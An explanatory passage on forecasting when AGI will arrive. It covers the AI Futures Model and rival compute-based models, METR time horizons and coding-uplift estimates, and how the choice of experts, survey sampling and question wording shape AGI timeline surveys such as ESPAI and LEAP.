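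Later models added the effect of AI on AI research. In the Full Takeoff Model, Tom Davidson divided research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. Each newly automated task speeds up the search for better algorithms, so the next task is automated sooner. His original settings gave AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that updated inputs move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

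Few forecasters now use the brain to estimate how much compute AGI would require, because they can observe what models do at each level of effective compute. The AI Futures Model keeps the rest of Cotra's method.

### The AI Futures Model, step by step

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, or full automation of coding. The version published in December 2025 reaches a date as follows.

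1. The forecaster chooses the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, started with three years.
2. The model relates METR's past horizons to the effective compute of the AI systems concerned, and extends the relationship to the chosen horizon. This gives the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires.
3. It projects the leading company's computing power and research staff. Growth in both slows down as the company runs into limits on chips, energy, money and recruits.
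4. It calculates how quickly these resources produce better software, including the help that researchers get from AI. Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more coding.
5. It repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which produces a probability for each date.

The feedback in step 4 is weaker than it sounds, because research also requires computing power for experiments and extra labour has diminishing returns. Thomas Kwa, who was lead author on METR's time-horizon paper, published a simplified alternative model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). If AI does 90% of research tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 10%, so their labour goes ten times as far. But Kwa's formula raises labour to a power well below one. With a power of 0.25, which is within his range,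 ten times the labour produces only 1.8 times the research, and automating 99% of tasks produces 3.2 times the research.

After the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Model estimates how long AI will take to match the best human researchers at "research taste", or skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. It then estimates when AI will reach general abilities, including TED-AI, the group's closest equivalent to AGI. The modellers call the step from research ability to general ability very rough, so the AGI date, which is the one most readers want, comes from one of the weakest parts of the model.

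Forecasters also adjust their models' results by judgement. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030, the model's result, to mid-2032. He was allowing for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He put a 10% chance on dates after 2085.

### From April 2025 to August 2026

The model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. With typical settings, it gave January 2027. The December 2025 model gave December 2031 for the same milestone, almost five years later.

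Most of that delay came from corrections to the model. About two years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug that exaggerated the speed-up. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments use. The remaining year came from new parameter estimates, partly because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the group expected.

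The forecasts then moved earlier again.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder | Lifland's median | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Late 2029 | 2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster doubling; Kokotajlo's lower threshold |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue methods |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to METR's results. The new task set showed faster growth, and newly tested models continued that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling time, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by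 about six months.

In August the group added two other ways to set the threshold. The first uses revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points that AI models gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The modellers extended that relationship to the revenue they thought a company would have when it built an Automated Coder. They gave more weight to the second, "coding uplift", which measures how much faster programmers work with AI.

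A simple version of the uplift method uses three estimates. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to rise from 1 (twice normal speed) to 19 (20 times normal speed), which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

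The threshold matters much less here than it does for time horizons. Raising it from 20-fold to 32-fold, the full model's typical value, adds less than four months. The present speed-up matters more, and nobody knows it well. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at about 4-fold. With the other two numbers unchanged, a speed-up of 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030, and a speed-up of 4 gives September 2027.

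Employee surveys also provided much of the evidence for the five-month doubling time. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first was the median for 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and the second was an average from a later survey.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters and the methods use the same projections of computing power. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own uplift numbers.

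The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The group had not made this clear before, so some of the change since winter may come from this assumption. Lifland still gave a 10% chance of a date before June 2027 and a 10% chance of one after October 2070. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier again, mostly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

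### Disputes over the threshold and the curve

Kokotajlo himself has asked whether an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. The difference is about ten doublings, which would take three years at the recent pace and six at the older one. It is also unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. The modellers accept this objection and added the uplift method partly because of it.

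They also accept that benchmarks are only a proxy for real work. Kokotajlo called METR's trend the best single source of evidence but limited, and said he would rather extrapolate from several years of good uplift studies. Such studies would measure real work directly, but they don't exist yet.

The disagreement over the shape of the curve is harder to resolve. An exponential trend has a constant doubling time. The AI Futures Project prefers a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. It argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the horizon has to become infinite at some point, which can't happen on an exponential curve.

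Small differences in the shape of the trend can have large effects on the date. Suppose the horizon's first doubling takes four months. If the doubling time stays constant, ten doublings take 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, ten take 26 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 10% longer, ten take 64 months. In the December 2025 model, switching to an exponential trend moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Kwa found that changing the parameter for this shape could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

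Past data cannot settle the shape of the trend. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, but the trend has sped up since then. The measuring scale may also distort the shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which makes the recent part of the trend a better guide than the part before 2025.

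Kwa responded with a model that leaves out time horizons. It has eight parameters instead of 33 and assumes that AI never fully automates research. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. But he described his parameter values as "basically educated guesses", and he could not test the model on the past because AI did little AI research before 2025. His result shows that a model can produce an early date without a superexponential curve, though his date still depends on his guesses about how quickly AI automates more work as it improves.

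### Judgement from using AI

Even these models depend partly on judgement. Kokotajlo, for example, lowered his threshold after seeing one new AI system. In December 2025 he intuitively expected the Automated Coder in less than five years. The model's date felt too late to him, but he mostly deferred to it.

Much of a forecaster's judgement concerns what current methods still lack. Kokotajlo finds most proposed limits unconvincing, because AI has overcome so many such limits in the past decade. He takes two seriously: unlike people, AI systems don't keep learning on the job, and they need far more examples to learn something. He thinks companies might automate AI research without solving either problem, and that the automated researchers could then solve both. A forecaster who thinks research itself requires learning on the job would expect a much later date from the same evidence.

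Forecasters can check such impressions by deciding in advance what would count as fast progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he compared that possibility with what happened. Horizons were growing about 50% faster than their historical rate, but much larger training runs had produced no big jump.

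Kokotajlo and his colleagues also gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner than they did. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the expectations of those who did must count slightly in its favour.

Most experts do not publish a model, but the written explanations from LEAP's panel give some idea of how they think. In late 2025 the panel answered questions about AI research, hiring, company valuations and data centres, which bear on AGI only indirectly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that people with similar forecasts often had very different reasons for them. Some attributed high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble,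 while others thought that AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring. Among those who expected few junior hires, some cited AI tools and outsourcing, and others cited the economy.

LEAP also asked how well AI would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But a quarter of the superforecasters had expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

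## Choosing which experts to ask

Most people who need a timeline can't build their own model, so they ask experts, and the answer depends heavily on which experts they choose. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. That spring, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected AGI around 2050. The two groups used different definitions, but neither was clearly easier to meet. The safety leaders' definition required AI that could take over more than 90% of all jobs, including physical ones, while LEAP's left out physical work and set a higher standard for the rest. Much of the 17-year gap therefore probably comes from which experts were asked.

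Members of a single panel also disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A panel with different members could easily have a different median.

### What makes someone an expert

To forecast when AGI will arrive, a person has to judge how fast AI research will advance and how hard people's jobs are to automate, then turn those judgments into probabilities. Few people have practice in all three tasks.

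Grace and colleagues describe the researchers they surveyed as experts in AI, not in forecasting, and some of the 2023 answers support this. Of 2,752 researchers who estimated when AI would reach milestones, 206 gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, such as a 40% chance by 2033 and a 30% chance by 2043. Such answers are inconsistent, because anything that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. Only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive.

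Researchers may also overrate the difficulty of the work they know best. When they named an occupation that would be among the last machines could take over, they most often chose computing and mathematical jobs (91 mentions, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners and 49 for managers). Nurses or labour economists might well have answered differently.

Superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that had answers within a few years. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI experts have no track record on AGI itself, and neither does anyone else. An organiser therefore has to select people by other criteria, such as publications, seniority, access to new models or accuracy on other questions. Each criterion selects a group with somewhat different views.

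### The main samples

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times. In 2016 it invited authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 it invited only a random half of the authors from the same conferences, because it was sharing the address list with another survey. For 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 authors. The fourth round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, invited tens of thousands of people and had more than 1,000 respondents, which suggests a lower response rate than in 2023.

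Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) ran a similar survey in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*. Of the 524 people who responded, 214 skipped the forecasting questions and a few more gave unusable answers. Their forecast date therefore comes from at most 296 people, or 11% of those they contacted.

| Sample | Who was in it | Answers (response rate) | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 |
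| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at the same two | 524 (20%) | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2022 | Half the authors at the same two | 738 (17%) | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | People attending a summit on existential risk | 59 | 2033 |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Invited panel | 339 experts at its founding | About 2050 |

The close agreement between the first three surveys is less impressive than it looks. ESPAI's HLMI covers every task, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. Respondents should have given this easier milestone an earlier date. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues also reworded many other questions. The teams overlapped too, since Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe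 had co-written the paper on the 2016 survey.

Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. Between the two full sets of conference authors, it moved only from 2058 to 2060. The starting date isn't 2061 because they reanalysed the 2016 answers with their own method. With only 49 people, the 14-year shift could be chance, but the comparison shows why surveying a fresh sample each time is a poor guide to whether individuals are changing their minds.

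LEAP's standing panel avoids this problem. It began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people from policy organisations and think tanks, plus a separate group of 60 superforecasters. Economists and policy specialists make up more than half of the experts, so LEAP's "median expert" is not a typical AI researcher. A standing panel can also lose some kinds of members faster than others. When Zhang and colleagues recontacted the 2016 respondents, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia made up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who didn't.

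Some widely quoted surveys did not include a question about when AGI would arrive. In a 2025 survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Tech Brew (2025) reported another survey of researchers, in which 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. Someone who thinks AGI needs new methods could give both majority answers. If they expected those methods within five years, they would be among the AAAI survey's 76% and still have a short timeline.

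### Why each group leans the way it does

People choose their jobs partly based on what they believe. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI within ten years. If 10% of those 200 go into AI safety, and 2% of the other 800 do, the safety field gains 20 people who expect AGI soon and 16 who don't. A survey of the safety field would find that most people in it expect AGI soon, even though only one in five of the original 1,000 researchers did and nobody changed their mind.

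Companies that aim to build AGI can also attract people who expect it sooner, since someone who thinks it is 50 years away has less reason to join one. Conference authors are self-selected too, though to a lesser degree, because people who think a line of research is hopeless seldom publish in it.

The safety leaders surveyed were also limited to people invited to the summit. Critics complained that the organisers had favoured one cluster of ideas and that some schools of thought about AI risk had few representatives. An organiser replied that some selection was fair for an event about existential risk. None of the 59 gave a date later than 2045 for a 50% chance of AGI, so even the latest date was slightly earlier than ESPAI's combined 2023 forecast for HLMI, although the definitions differ.

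People inside AI companies may also expect AGI soon because they use new models before anyone else. This advantage is real but probably too small to explain the whole gap between their forecasts and those of academics. At the recent pace, METR's time horizon doubles once or twice in six months. Seeing models six months early might therefore justify moving a date by months, but not by 15 years, unless employees see something in the new models that the public trend doesn't reflect.

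Company heads aren't sampled for a survey but choose when to make statements, often without giving a definition or a probability. Their talk of AGI within one to four years is therefore hard to compare with a survey median. Some of them are aware of how they sound. Amodei (2024), for example, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that he and his company, Anthropic, had said relatively little about AI's benefits partly to avoid looking like propagandists.

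Lists of such statements can add further problems. A list in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives 2028–2030 as the forecast of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, but cites only "various statements". It also takes the date 2027 from *AI 2027*, although that was the year its lead author considered most likely, not his median.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that these companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The statement gives no date for when this might happen. There is no count of employees who read it and decided not to sign, so the signatures don't show what share of insiders agree with that claim.

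### Who took part in ESPAI

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached for its ESPAI survey did not answer. How much this matters depends on how far their views differ from those of the researchers who did. If their dates would have been ten years later on average, the average for all researchers would be 8.5 years later than the average for those who answered (0.85 × 10). AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods compares ESPAI with a later survey of similar size that had a 4% response rate, where the same ten-year difference would produce an error of 9.6 years. Raising the response rate from 4% to 15% therefore does little by itself to reduce the error. It helps mainly if the extra respondents would otherwise have stayed away because of their views.

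AI Impacts tried several ways to reach researchers who might otherwise have ignored its survey, which took about 16 minutes. It first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. It also sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their opinions about risk.

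This seems to have worked fairly well. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 3,270 opened the survey, and 492 of those left without answering anything. About 97% of the people who did not take part therefore never saw a question, so they can't have been put off by one. Some may still have recognised the organisers or remembered an earlier round. In 2022 Katja Grace, who leads the survey, had tried different combinations of institutional names and logos in the invitations. She noticed no systematic effect on response rates, but this was not a careful experiment.

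Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. They found these differences:

- People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common, although they made up only about a tenth of either group.
- Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited.
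- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average.

Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the others, so their underrepresentation makes the forecast later. They made up about 39% of those who gave both a date for HLMI and their region. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise that share to about 46% and move the forecast a little less than a year earlier. Most of the other characteristics had no statistically significant relationship with answers about HLMI.

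The shortage of industry researchers is harder to dismiss. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and their work was cited less. Industry researchers who answer may also differ from those who don't. Staff who are busy training the newest models probably have the least time for surveys, and comparing respondents with non-respondents by employer and citations can't show whether they have seen different things at work.

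AI Impacts also checked whether people worried about AI were overrepresented in the survey. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which puts a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. The median probability of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, both for the whole sample and for respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject. This is good evidence that safety researchers did not push the median up to 5%. AI Impacts does not report the same comparison for the HLMI date, where it would be equally useful.

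Some researchers decline surveys because of their opinions. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts included a link for people to explain why they were declining. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down.

### The charge of alarmism

The 2023 survey made headlines in January 2024 for its estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction, and several researchers objected. Some quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suspected that its funders had influenced it. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which support effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival.

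Others criticised the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read them and declined to take part. He said many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer" and some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without saying how it might happen.

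Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the sample for AI Impacts' survey, which left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, as she generally does when strangers ask her to do more work, and suspected that the survey therefore attracted junior people who get less email.

Grace told Scientific American that a complaint about ties to effective altruism was probably hard to prevent. She pointed out that she had written an essay on the counterarguments to AI causing human extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. She also argued that at least one survey should measure whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. In the later *FAQ*, she added that money for this kind of work had been easy to find, so there was little reason to please any particular funder. Much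 of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias.

Her answer addresses deliberate slanting better than the subtler worry that funders and organisers who share an outlook will find the same questions interesting. However, most of the criticism concerns the questions about risk. Respondents were told to assume that HLMI will exist when they answered questions about its consequences. When asked when HLMI would arrive, they could write "never", and the analysts kept those answers by counting them as 100 million years.

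Mitchell's objections matter more for timelines. She was right that highly cited researchers were less likely to respond. Citation counts had no significant effect on HLMI dates, but that comparison included only about 230 people, too few to detect a modest difference. As for the missing conferences, respondents from the four venues added in 2023 gave nearly the same HLMI date as those from the original two. But all six venues publish mainly technical work, so this is weak evidence of how ethics researchers would answer. Dietterich's refusal removed his views on dates as well as on risk.

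### Recruiting a panel

An organiser can't remove all of these biases but can make them visible. The procedure below combines steps from ESPAI and LEAP with a direct check on people who decline to take part.

1. **List the people before inviting anyone.** The list might contain last year's authors at named conferences (including ethics conferences), technical staff at named companies, economists who have published on automation, and forecasters above a stated level of accuracy. Without a list, nobody can calculate a response rate.
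2. **Set the size of each group in advance and draw names at random within it.** Invite extra people from groups that usually respond less, such as industry researchers. Don't let volunteers join or members recruit their friends.
3. **Invite known critics separately.** A random draw may miss the few people who have argued hardest against the common view. Ask several of them from different schools of thought, and report their answers apart from the random sample.
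4. **Send a neutral invitation.** Pay everyone the same, send reminders, and leave risk and early dates out of the description.
5. **Pay some of the people who declined to answer one question.** Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people respond and 30% of them expect AGI by 2035. The organiser picks 50 of the other 800 at random and offers each of them $500 for that answer alone. If all 50 accept and 20% of them expect AGI by 2035, the estimate for the full list is 22% (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 20%).
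6. **Ask what might have shaped each person's view.** Useful questions cover employer, financial stake in AI, access to unreleased models, and the date the person expected before taking their present job. If people at AGI companies already had short timelines when they joined, inside knowledge can't be the main reason for those timelines.
7. **Publish the gaps beside the result.** For each group, give the number of people listed, reached and answering, along with its own median. Show how the overall date changes when each group is left out. Name any group that the panel could not reach, such as staff whose employers forbid them to answer, and say whether its absence probably makes the date too early or too late.

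## Wording the question

Even a well-chosen panel gives different dates when the organiser changes the wording. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly split researchers into two roughly equal groups and gave both the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but asked for the answer in a different form. One group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, and the other within 34 years.

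### Years or probabilities

The researchers who said 17 years answered a fixed-probabilities question. AI Impacts gave them three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and for each they wrote how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The others answered a fixed-years question, in which they saw three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and wrote how likely HLMI was by each. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave later dates in the fixed-years version in 2023, as in their earlier surveys, although a person with a settled belief would give the same forecast either way.

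Counting from 2023, the two answers are 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 lies between them because the analysts gave both formats equal weight. The 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a team that changed formats between rounds could report a large change of opinion when nobody had changed their mind. This doesn't explain the 2023 shift, because even the fixed-years answer of 34 years was shorter than the 37 years that both formats combined gave in 2022.

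One plausible explanation is that many respondents have no settled belief and write whatever looks reasonable on the form. Someone who vaguely feels that HLMI is a few decades off might give it a 10%, 30% and 60% chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 50 years, which puts the median about 40 years away. Asked instead for the years that match the three probabilities, the same person might write 5, 20 and 50, which also looks reasonable but puts the median at 20 years.

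Nobody knows which format is more accurate, because HLMI hasn't arrived. AI Impacts also used both formats for 39 narrower tasks, but checking the answers only against tasks that AI can already do would favor the format with the earlier dates, because those are the tasks that came early. A fair test would also count the tasks that respondents expected AI to do by now but that it still can't.

The gap doesn't appear in every survey. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning it perceives or feels things from its own point of view. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the median dates from the two formats. But in the raw answers, researchers who gave probabilities put the chance by 2100 at 70%,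 while those who gave years reached 90% by then. People asked for years had no way to answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues think may have made those dates earlier. The survey's fixed dates also ran 76 years ahead, compared with AI Impacts' usual 50, so the choice of years may matter as well as the format.

Comparing two surveys requires knowing which question format each one used. Müller and Bostrom, for example, asked only for years, so their median of 2040 comes from the format that gave earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys.

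### Percentages or odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger wording effect when it asked about human extinction. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. In a separate survey of 912 college graduates, the median was 5%.

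In a follow-up, the institute showed the same sample of graduates ten examples of known odds, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. The graduates then completed the phrase "1 in X" for human extinction. The median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

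The follow-up changed the notation and the examples at the same time. People mostly see percentages used for fairly likely events, such as election results, and "1 in X" used for lotteries, so the notation alone might suggest how likely an event is. But an example as small as 1 in 10 million might have the same effect. Commenters on the announcement proposed separating the two effects by showing some people the lightning example as 0.0003% and others less extreme odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die.

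It is also unclear how much this applies to experts. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that an effect could be a hundred times smaller and still be enormous.

Katja Grace doubts that an experiment in which asking differently produced lower answers undermines the 5% median in her own survey for human extinction or something similarly bad. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she argues that a researcher who meant one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, and that confusion about tiny numbers can't explain the many answers of 10% or more. Researchers who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. She adds that she knows of only one such experiment, and that the lower answers may not be more reliable.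 Her argument works well against rounding errors, but it is weaker against the possibility that people have no number in mind until the form suggests a range.

Most timeline questions concern probabilities between 10% and 90%, so this effect probably moves median dates very little. It matters more for the earliest dates. A forecaster who writes "1%" for AGI by the end of 2027 may mean 1 in 50 or 1 in 100,000, and a government deciding whether to prepare for that year would treat those odds very differently.

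### A chance or a share of the vote

In summer 2025 the LEAP panel's organisers described three possible levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. Under "slow progress", AI is a capable assistant. Under "moderate progress", it is an effective collaborator that can do almost any freelance software job of up to five days. Under "rapid progress", it can match or surpass the best people in most fields, write prize-worthy novels and outperform every freelance software engineer.

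Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. They used these figures to support one of their five main findings, that experts expect much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

But the question on the panellists' form was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, when the institute plans to hold a vote. The 23% was a predicted share of that vote. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the mismatch and added it to an earlier critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Bouchard compared it to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

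titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, then worked out how much the difference could matter. The report's main text gave the figure as the chance of rapid progress, and a footnote described it as the chance that the panel would choose "rapid". The form itself asked for the share of panellists who would choose it. The same person can give three different answers to these.

Suppose a panellist, Maya, believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if progress is slower. Her chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

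0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 20.7% + 15.4% ≈ 36%

Maya still gives rapid progress itself a 23% chance. The other 13 percentage points in her answer come from her doubts about the panel. If she thought the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not progress was rapid, her answer would be 28%.

To predict a share of the vote, she also has to reduce several possible outcomes to one number, and the best number depends on the scoring. Suppose she is sure that 80% of panellists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and that 10% will choose it otherwise. LEAP scores single-number forecasts by the square of the error, so her best answer is the average, weighted by her 23% probability of rapid progress, which is 26% (0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 10%). If LEAP used the absolute size of the error instead, her best answer would be 10%, because she thinks that result is much more likely than 80%.

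Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. Bouchard gives the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will give the same answer, so someone who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not might well answer 100%, although the best answer under LEAP's scoring would be about 51%.

It is therefore hard to convert the 23% into a belief about AI. If panellists ignored the wording and simply gave the chance of rapid progress, they believed that chance was 23%. If they predicted the average share of the panel that would choose "rapid", and expected 90% to choose it after rapid progress and 20% otherwise, they believed rapid progress had a 4% chance. If they expected shares of 60% and 5% instead, they believed the chance was 33%.

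Some of them certainly misread it, including one superforecaster, David Mathers, who said that he had. The scenario descriptions ran to several pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. The report's own writers confused the three versions. The institute had already dropped another LEAP question, about AI in schools, because forecasters interpreted it in opposite ways.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, its research director, objected that the error did not greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each main finding. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but pointed out that only a handful of its 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, so people looking for a number to quote were likely to choose this one.

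### Why ask about the panel at all

The institute asked its question indirectly because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress has been rapid, and nobody can score the forecasts if the matter can't be settled. More generally, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of distant events wait a long time for feedback and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Panel resolution settles a question by what a group of experts later says, which gives an organiser an outcome to score forecasts against and to pay people for predicting.

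Karger also argued that a panel's verdict is more trustworthy than any one member's. He imagined a panellist, Bob, who will say that progress has been rapid whatever happens. Bob can still usefully predict what his colleagues will say, and the institute can reward him for getting it right.

titotal replied that a single question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. One person may say there is a 50% chance that the panel chooses "rapid" because progress itself seems a toss-up. Another may say 50% because the panel seems likely to answer at random. Their beliefs about AI could be completely different.

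Paying people to predict a panel's answer also gives a panellist a reason to leave out of the forecast anything that the others will never learn or accept. This problem is smaller if the panel votes in 2030, after everyone has seen what AI can do, than if forecasters predict one another's present opinions. The institute tried the second approach in its 2022 tournament, paying bonuses for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts, to test whether this skill is an early sign of reliability on long-range questions. The participants who predicted others' forecasts best gave lower chances of extinction, but this can't show whether their own estimates were better.

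The forecasters may also vote. A panellist who predicted a large vote for "rapid" could vote for it to improve their own score, although one vote in a panel of 339 changes the share by only 0.3 percentage points. The institute said it would use a method that rewards honest votes but had not yet chosen one. Large prizes for the top few forecasters can also encourage them to exaggerate.

Forecasters also need to know who will vote. The LEAP question described the panel as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, but the shares were about 22% and 20% when the panel was founded.

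In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute used a clearer form for its AGI question. Panellists gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, then, assuming this happens, estimated the year. Because the event either happens or doesn't, nobody can confuse its probability with a share of the vote, but the answers still mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel.

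This wording also makes the experts' median of 2050 conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. If it does, they put the chance of agreement at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057 or 2058. This is only approximate, because it combines medians from separate answers.

titotal suggested replacing the original LEAP question with three:

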